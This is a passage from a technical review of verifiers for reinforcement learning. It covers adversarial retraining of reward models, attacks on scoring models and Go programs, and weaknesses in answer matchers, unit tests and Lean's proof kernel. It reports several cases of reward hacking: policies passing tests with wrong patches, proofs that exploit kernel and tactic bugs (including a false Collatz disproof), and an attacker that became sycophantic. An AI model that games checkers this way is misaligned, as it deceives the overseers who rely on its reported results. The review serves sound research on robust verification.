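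*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels individual reasoning steps without human annotators. A sneaky generator alters a correct step in a solution. Another language model then tries several times to finish the problem from each version of the step. If it succeeds at least 75 percent of the time from the original and never from the altered version, the altered step counts as wrong. A critic then judges the altered step and gets a reward of +1 for catching the error or −1 for missing it. The generator gets the opposite reward.

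Two rounds of this game helped raise the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, from 70.8 to 77.7 percent. The game worked better when the generator and critic were closely matched. The generator was weaker at first, so for the second round Chen and colleagues paired the improved generator with the original critic.

The labels still depend on known final answers, which determine whether an attempt succeeded. Both players also learned their roles from steps that people had marked. ProcessBench mostly tests the critic on mistakes that models make while trying to solve a problem, so the higher score does not measure how well the critic would resist a new generator trained to deceive it.

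## Whether retraining on known attacks makes a reward model robust

The games that train a verifier against a deceiver need known answers, but developers use reward models mostly for requests that have none. They can still use a simpler loop:

1. Search for outputs that the reward model scores too high.
2. Pair each one with a better output for the same request, and label it the loser.
3. Add the pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model.
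4. Attack the new model, and repeat.

The new pairs have a strong effect on training because the loss is largest for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. A mislabeled pair has an equally strong effect and teaches the model to reject a good output. Researchers therefore have to confirm that each output is bad, and they can't rely on the reward model's own score to do so. Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for other sources of labels.

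### Labels from disagreement between models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write outputs that the target model rates highly and the second model rates very low. The attacker's reward is

R1 − λ R2, if R1 is above T

R1 − C, otherwise

R1 is the target's score and R2 the second model's, both rescaled to the same average and spread. The threshold T is the average score the target gives to an ordinary model's answers to the same request, and C is a constant that makes missing the threshold always worse than reaching it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, an output with R1 = 1 and R2 = −3 gets a reward of 31, while an output with R1 = R2 = 3 gets −27. Once an output reaches the threshold, the attacker therefore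 gains far more by lowering R2 than by raising R1.

They kept only outputs that passed the threshold and caused unusually strong disagreement. Each became the loser in a new pair, with an above-average ordinary answer as the winner.

Disagreement is an indirect sign of poor quality, so they checked it in a synthetic setting that treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary outputs and −0.70 among the attacker's. The labels are therefore fairly reliable for the strange text the attacker writes, but would be close to arbitrary for ordinary answers.

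The attacks also worked on three leading public reward models. An attack counted as successful if the reward model gave the attacker's output the higher score in a pair but a judge preferred the other output. Four people judged 50 pairs for each reward model, and two language models judged attacks on 128 requests.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
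| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The Skywork model overrated answers that only repeated the request, the 70-billion-parameter model failed to penalize gibberish in the middle of long texts, and the largest model gave high scores to text without punctuation. People judged that about a fifth of the attacks on the largest model had failed. If those outputs were as good as the ordinary answers, labelling them as worse would train the model on incorrect labels.

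Bukharin and colleagues did not retrain these three models, but they tested the full loop of attack and retraining on reward models with 8 billion parameters, adding about 1,000 pairs and training from scratch each round. After two rounds, newly trained attackers no longer succeeded. A policy trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, its best quality was only slightly higher, so the main gain was that quality began to decline later. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to each other.

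Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses outputs that both models overrate. The attacker's reward even steers it away from them. In the synthetic setting, the two models differed only in the random order of their training data, so an error that comes from the data itself, such as a preference for long answers, would probably appear in both. Even so, policies trained with Adv-RM exploited length very little.

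### Labels from a deliberately bad policy

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, label each answer good or bad according to which policy wrote it. Their method, REFORM, trains a policy on preferences with the winners and losers swapped, so that it writes bad answers. At each position, REFORM takes this policy's five most likely tokens and adds the one that gives the text so far the highest reward, after adjusting for fluency. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM uses a normally trained policy and picks tokens that lower the reward.

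REFORM assumes that a bad policy's text stays bad and a good policy's text stays good, even though the search steers both. Two of the published examples show how this can fail. In one, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The good policy produced a garbled refusal, which the reward model scored at −3.56. REFORM counts this as a good answer that the model undervalued, though the low score seems reasonable. In the other, a user asks how to steal personal data. The originally preferred response explains how and scores 3.38, while a misspelled explanation from the bad policy scores 6.03. Ranking the original above the misspelled version corrects an error about spelling, but the preferred response still helps with a crime.

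Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers: Anthropic's HH (42,537 training pairs) and BeaverTails (about 75,000). They made variants of the 5 percent of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, which they expected to influence training most. Because they varied both sides of each pair, this added about 10 percent to the data. They then retrained the reward model from scratch. Fine-tuning the existing model on only the new pairs reduced its accuracy on BeaverTails from 68.8 to 51.5 percent, close to chance.

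The robustness test used another language model to edit test answers by padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, these edits reduced accuracy less for the retrained models than for ordinary reward models, although capitalisation was a partial exception. Accuracy on unedited answers fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on HH and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails, which is within the sampling error for 512 test examples. Gemini rated policies trained with the retrained reward models as good as before or slightly less harmful.

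These results show that the retrained model better resists four fixed kinds of edit. Pathmanathan and Huang did not rerun their search on the retrained model, so it is unclear whether the search would find new errors as easily as before.

### An attack left out of training

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested retrained models against a kind of attack left out of training. They group reward models with retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query, and rerankers, which sort those passages. All three score texts, and all fail when an irrelevant or rejected text outscores a relevant or preferred one.

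For most attacks, their training requires only that an edited text should not score higher than the original. It adds a penalty for each edited text,

penalty = w × max(0, score of edited text − score of original)²

where w sets the strength. An edit that raises the score by 2 costs 4w, and an edit that lowers it costs nothing. No one has to judge whether the original answer is good, because random damage rarely improves a text. This makes false labels less likely than in Adv-RM or REFORM, but it covers only damaged versions of existing texts. It does not teach the model to recognise a fluent answer that is wrong.

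The combined training used random edits to characters and words, token swaps guided by gradients, unrelated sentences inserted into the text, and small shifts in the token embeddings. The held-out attack used a language model to suggest replacement words that fit the context. Each swapping attack could try 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. To succeed, edits and swaps had to raise a rejected answer's score above the preferred one's, while inserted sentences only had to raise a preferred answer's score.

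| Attack | Used in training | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps that fit the context | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | Yes | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

(The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps.)

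Retraining nearly eliminated the effect of inserted sentences, but character and word edits and gradient-guided swaps still worked most of the time, even though the model had trained on them. The attack left out of training became slower but succeeded almost as often. Training on a single attack sometimes made a model more vulnerable to another. After a reranker was trained on character and word edits, the success rate of inserted sentences rose from 21.1 to 23.0 percent. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness but raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9 to 100 percent.

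The reward model lost little accuracy in becoming more robust. The combined training lowered its average accuracy on two preference tests from 63.3 to 62.9 percent, and it slightly improved the retriever and the reranker.

Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter policies with ordinary and retrained reward models. With a weak KL penalty, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the answers from the retrained model's policy in 46.3 percent of comparisons and those from the ordinary model's policy in 42.6 percent. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 percent. The policies trained with the retrained models drifted less from their starting point. The improvement is small, and it does not seem to come from better accuracy on ordinary preferences, because a more heavily retrained reward model fitted those preferences worse than the original model and still produced better policies.

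### Changing the score without retraining

Some newer methods use known attacks in other ways. *HARVE* (2026) edits only the vector w that turns a reward model's internal state into a score. It takes pairs where the model prefers a hacked output to a good one, and computes the average difference between their internal states for each kind of hack. It then removes the part of w that responds to these differences:

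new w = w − α P w

Here P projects onto the directions of the known hacks, and α sets the strength of the edit. When α is 1, movement along those directions no longer affects the score. The edit needs no further training, but it can only remove directions for which examples already exist.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to find exploits and a separate auditor to detect them from the reward model's internal state. An attacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it was not directly rewarded for this. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. If different exploits leave similar traces inside a reward model, an auditor may generalise better than the retrained scorers did.

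### Testing with fresh attacks

A retrained model may resist old attacks only because it has learned to recognise them. Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is final, using knowledge of how the defence works. It recommends counting an input as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each work on half the inputs, but on different halves, their average success rate is 50 percent even though every input is vulnerable.

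According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), testing a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it is useful only as a sanity check. The paper adds that if an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, this suggests the adaptive attack is badly designed. In work on language models, many academic evaluations still use attacks that don't adapt to the defence, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

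By this standard, REFORM's four fixed edits are weak evidence of robustness. Adv-RM's evidence is stronger because Bukharin and colleagues trained new attackers against each retrained model, but those attackers all used the same method. Tamber and colleagues ran a new search against every retrained model and included an unfamiliar kind of attack. They also found that a small search budget can make a defence look much stronger than it is. When Li and colleagues attacked retrained judges again, strings from a new search fooled the judges far more often than strings held out from the old one, which shows why it matters that the search is run after retraining.

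*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an even clearer example from a small physics task, where a simulation supplies the right answer. It studies a neural network that infers which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacker learned to make the network fail by interfering with its input. Retraining the network cut this attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 percent. A new attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

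### The game of Go

The longest contest between retraining and new attacks has been in the board game Go. The Go programs are players with learned evaluations, not verifiers of outputs, but the comparison is useful because the rules determine who won each game. If retraining fails, false labels cannot be the reason, though they might be with a reward model.

In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines many possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that can beat KataGo by exploiting errors in these estimates. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect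 the danger until it is too late to save the ring, although an amateur would capture the group inside. This "cyclic" attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a measure of how much it searches before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games, according to FAR.AI's results page *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against later versions. They also tried two defences of their own. One alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which can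 relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table also includes an earlier result against the May 2023 version. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker with that used to train its opponent.

| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
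| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker in the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Last attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
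| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Most of the other successful attacks were new forms of the cyclic attack, with a larger ring or a different group inside it. People find all these forms about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not learn the general idea from the examples it was trained on.

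Retraining did make attacks harder. The program retrained over nine rounds beat nearly all the attackers from earlier rounds, and when it searched more, it almost always beat the separately trained attacker too. But it became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66 percent of its games to the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences. They therefore suggest that faster ways to find varied attacks might eventually make repeated retraining work.

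Later work has not settled the matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with the usual convolutional ones and reduced losses to the original cyclic attacker from 70.4 to 23.9 percent. The games started from 24 known cyclic positions, and they did not train a new attacker against their network. KataGo added transformers to its main training run in August 2026, after they proved stronger and more efficient in ordinary play. Gains in ordinary play did not protect earlier versions from attack.

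A reward model usually faces less adversarial pressure than these Go programs. A policy in training can raise its score by writing better answers, while a Go attacker trains only to beat one program. This may be why the reward models that Tamber and colleagues retrained improved policy training even though a direct search could still fool them.

The Go experiments are also a reason for caution about Adv-RM's result that attackers stopped succeeding after two rounds. In the nine-round loop, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their opponents, which made those defences look strong. The round 9 attacker beat all of those defences, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. The separately trained Go attacker needed 1,401 GPU-days, while each Adv-RM attacker trained for about eight GPU-days on faster chips. A longer or more varied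 search might still find weaknesses in the retrained reward models.

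## The case for exact checkers, and how those fail

If a fixed program can check the outputs, developers do not have to keep retraining a verifier against new attacks. A confident tone does not affect whether code compiles, and an answer matcher rejects a lone colon when the correct answer is 12. The program's verdict on a strange output depends on its written rules, not on how a network generalises from training data, so anyone who reads the rules can work out the verdict in advance.

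This is why many developers preferred rule-based rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, DeepSeek chose them for DeepSeek-R1 because they are hard to hack, and the developers of PRIME, another training method, call exact matching unhackable. Gupta and Joshi consider DeepSeek's choice sound. The rule-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested almost never accepted a wrong answer.

An exact checker is meant to apply its rule exactly, but the rule may be the wrong one, and the program that applies it may have bugs.

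### Answer matchers

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from an output, standardizes its notation and compares it with the answer key. It errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. The matchers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected some correct answers in mathematics. They did much worse on general science questions, where Gupta and Joshi report that they accepted only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a matcher had rejected, which found that 38.5 percent were correct.

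Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such errors without hand grading. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so a matcher that rejects a rewrite has rejected a correct answer. Xin scored each matcher only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle.

| Matcher | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
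|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows are the same program with different settings, one of which is for LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write mathematics. The two settings disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewrites, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that researchers rarely report. Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. For example, the LaTeX setting might accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

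The number of scored rewrites ranges from 22,953 to 31,266 across the four matchers because they are supposed to handle different things, so the comparison is rough, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The percentages are also not estimates of how much reward a policy would lose, because models don't produce these rewrites at the rates in the test.

The cascade also accepts wrong answers. It compares the text first, then the numbers, then the formulas, and its numerical stage accepts anything within 0.01 percent of the key. It therefore rejects 1,001 when the key is 1,000, a difference of 0.1 percent, but accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. With a key of 250,000, it accepts everything from 249,975 to 250,025. Xin submitted 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with a key below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a key of 10,000 or more, while the other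 three matchers rejected all 1,287. The cascade's average error rate of 16 percent doesn't reflect its performance on either group, and a test that used only keys below 10,000 would have missed the problem.

A policy benefits from this error only if it can already get very close to the right number. This limits the damage, but wrong answers to counting problems are often that close, because a typical mistake is to miss a single case. Requiring whole numbers to match exactly would remove the error.

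### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 7, 9]. A function that returns the last number passes both tests. Unit tests therefore tend to accept wrong programs, which is the opposite of the error answer matchers tend to make.

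Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Rajan (2026) measured how easily an attacker can find such gaps. The audit sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. For each problem, an agent submits a patch (a change to the code), and a set of tests decides whether it solves the problem. An attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong on 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks. With a single attempt, it succeeded on 18.4 percent. On R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, the attacker succeeded on at least 25 percent.

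These figures show how many tasks have a gap that a determined attacker can find, not how many accepted patches are wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, studied the second question using patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the same benchmark, which had not been asked to fool the tests. They added tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8 percent of the patches that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place.

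Stricter tests can also reject correct programs, especially if the test writer works from the reference patch and demands details the task never required. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found new tests of this kind in 53 of them, which they revised or removed. It also describes a review of 138 tasks from the benchmark, each by at least six experienced engineers. The reviewers found tests tied to one implementation and requirements that the task description did not mention.

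Language models have so far been poor at writing the missing tests without supervision. In Rajan's audit, 61.9 percent of the tests that models wrote as repairs were defective and rejected the reference patch. A lower score under stricter tests is also not always more accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite an extended test suite for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The suite rejected programs that the original tests had accepted, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

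A checker can apply its test correctly and still reward the wrong thing. One checker for logic puzzles checks only the predicted labels, and policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them.

### What Lean's kernel certifies

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, so a proof checker avoids the main weakness of unit tests. The most popular one in current AI work is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Users usually build a proof with tactics, which are small programs that fill in steps. Lean translates the result into a fully explicit proof, and its kernel checks that every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. A bug in a tactic does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the resulting faulty proof.

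If the kernel has no bugs and Lean's logic is consistent, the kernel is sound against every prover. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) emphasise in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this guarantee covers only the formal statement. Somebody has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful.

A translator who forgets Lean's arithmetic conventions can turn a true claim into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The equation (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3. Division by zero also gives zero.

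Other statements are trivially true. An early version of one problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained conditions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could solve the problem without doing any combinatorics.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. Lean could confirm the fault in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the conditions contradicted each other. Many of the rest are only warnings, for example that a statement divides by something the program could not prove was never zero. The same problem can also appear in several versions, so the total is not an error rate.

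The defects can raise scores by making a problem trivial to prove, as contradictory conditions do, or lower them by making it impossible to prove, as a false statement does. One problem in the ProverBench benchmark requires a proof of a formula with two variables swapped. The mistake was already in the original problem, so even a perfect translation would have been unprovable.

Faithfulness is hard to judge even for careful auditors. In one of the audit's examples, the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the condition essential, but the theorem holds without it given the axiom of choice, which Lean's logic includes. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise but still true.

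The problem is more serious when a model writes the formal statements during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were correct.

### Axioms and the program around the kernel

Lean's kernel accepts axioms without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but a file can declare others. A dishonest prover could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then cite it. The keyword *sorry*, which marks a gap in an unfinished proof, also works by adding an axiom. A simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so anyone who runs it can detect both tricks.

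The software around the kernel is larger and can fail in more ways. Until version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one tactic report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. They conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are thin evidence for such a general claim, but they are evidence that a policy can trick a proof checker, at least if "proof checker" means all the software that produces the verdict.

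More recently, the editor marked a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, traces this to a bug in Lean's code for extracting substrings. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Lean's developers recommend different checks for different levels of trust. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, they count AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and advise users to check such proofs with a program called Comparator. It works as follows:

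1. The person posing the problem writes a trusted file that contains the statement and leaves the proof blank.
2. Comparator builds the submitted file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof as plain data.
3. Comparator checks that the submitted statement, and every definition it uses, is identical to the trusted version.
4. It rejects the proof if it relies on any axiom that is not on an approved list.
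5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again from the beginning.

The third step catches a prover that redefines a term to make the theorem trivial. The last step catches theorems that the submitted file added without passing them to the kernel.

In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let a malicious program get Lean's kernel to accept any theorem. The attack worked only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Comparator was not affected because it exports the proof, without the program, before checking it.

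*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to grade solutions to 68 mathematical problems that had no answer key because nobody had solved them when the benchmark was built. Two earlier benchmarks of open problems used purpose-built checking programs, and two problems were removed from one of them in July 2026 because the programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the model tries to prove or disprove each conjecture in one isolated environment, and Comparator checks the result in another. Only the submitted Lean source passes between the two, so tampering with Lean in the first environment does not affect the check. The best of five AI systems scored 3 percent on the benchmark.

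Comparator still needs a statement that is faithful to the original problem. Most of the benchmark's statements come from a public library. An automatic pipeline produced the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the website the problems come from, checked each of those against the original.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Replaying a proof through the kernel does not help if the kernel itself is wrong. The clearest example involves the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

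On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with AI assistance, that he knew was invalid. It contained no gaps, and both the official kernel and a recent version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted it. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar had found a bug in Lean's kernel and used it to playfully introduce his company, which works with a proof checker that has itself been proved correct.

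*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The bug concerned nested types. For example, a programmer can define a tree as a label and a list of smaller trees, which places the tree type inside the list type. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. Some types take a parameter that none of their contents mention. The kernel dropped these unused parameters from the auxiliary type and therefore never checked the expressions in those positions. A proof with an invalid expression in such a position could lead the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

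Lean's ordinary front end checks these expressions and would have rejected the definition, but the disproof used a program to send it straight to the kernel.

nanoda also checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component from a structured value, nanoda did not verify the name of the value's type. The disproof was built around both bugs: the expression that the official kernel never inspected was one that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and its repair came a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

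On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. An hour later, Lean's developers published a fix that makes the kernel check the missing arguments. In their notes to the repaired version, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), they warn that the bug also worked against Comparator and urge users who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

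This was a deliberate demonstration, and people who read the disproof could see that it was cheating. In a training run, no one reads the policy's proofs this way. If the two kernels had supplied the reward, the disproof would have received the maximum.

### More than one kernel

Comparator can now run a proof through several kernels and reject it if any kernel does. The Lean Language Reference lists four kernels besides the official one. Two have correctness proofs, a third has a partial one, and the fourth is nanoda. The bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how much a second kernel helps. The table covers the Collatz bug, one from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), and three from its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

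| Repaired | What went wrong in the official kernel | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | It did not check arguments for unused parameters | Yes, in an older version, through a separate bug |
| 10 August | It did not recognise that some types might be propositions | No |
| 14 September | Its answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | No |
| 14 September | It skipped a safeguard when it could not tell whether something was a proposition | Yes |
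| 14 September | A counter used in managing memory could overflow | No |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the three September bugs with the company's internal models. All three require a specially constructed input, so they matter for untrusted proofs but hardly at all for mathematicians checking their own work. Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, among many others.

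A second kernel clearly helps, but less than it would if kernels failed independently and at random. In that case, two kernels that each accepted one faulty proof in a thousand would both accept only one in a million. But a prover that knows a bug in each kernel can exploit both bugs in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did. Kernels can also share a bug. The code for nested types in lean4lean, another kernel, is adapted from the official kernel and had the same bug.

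Developers can compare kernels on collections of valid and invalid proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that an experimental kernel accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 invalid ones. Like any test suite, this measures completeness and soundness only on known examples. A proof that the kernel is correct would cover every input, but it would still depend on the program that checked it.

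### Repairs and intentions

A repair to an exact checker can remove a whole class of errors. Once the kernel checks the arguments it used to skip, no proof can exploit that omission. Retraining a reward model gives no comparable assurance. The one that Tamber and colleagues retrained remained vulnerable to an attack left out of the training. The cause of an exact checker's failure is also easier to find. No single missing line explains why a judge accepts a colon, but Gopinathan reduced the Collatz disproof to a small example that pointed to a missing check.

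Fixing a bug does not show how many others remain, and the number found in one summer suggests there are more. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two Lean and formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet 256 dollars on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max expects it to happen because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects more kernel bugs, but thinks experts will spot the resulting proofs, because a trick that gets past a kernel tends to fail when someone examines the proof in another way. For instance, writing out the Collatz disproof's invalid definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error.

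The bet also covers proofs of a subtly wrong statement, which repairing the kernel would not prevent. Reservoir's *Comparator* documentation gives an example in which all the software works as designed. In one challenge, the prover must fill in a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge's setter wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, so the proposition should be "true" or "false". But a prover can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator's developers therefore require an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open. If a language model does that check, the verdict again depends on a learned judge.

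## The case that most verifier errors do little harm

Even exact checkers make mistakes, so any developer who trains a policy must accept some errors in the reward. Many researchers expect the policy to learn well anyway, because training averages over thousands of verdicts. Random errors should largely cancel out, while the difference in reward between right and wrong answers remains.

### How random errors weaken the signal

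Suppose a verifier makes only random errors, with a false positive rate of f and a false negative rate of m. Let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Then

expected reward = f + J c, where J = 1 − f − m

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, J is 0.7. A wrong output earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. Suppose a quarter of the outputs in a large group are correct. With an exact oracle, the average is 0.25, so a correct output lies 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. With the noisy verifier, the average is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275, so a correct output lies 0.525 above it on average and a wrong one 0.175 below. The constant f cancels and both differences shrink to 0.7 times their former size, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

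GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the noise raises from 0.433 to 0.447, so the overall factor is 0.68. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the factor is exactly J in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.50.

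### Whether noise changes the end result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect a whole training run. Their analysis is a mean-field one, meaning that it replaces the random variation between groups with its average. If p is the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly, then in the simplest case

rate of change of p = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

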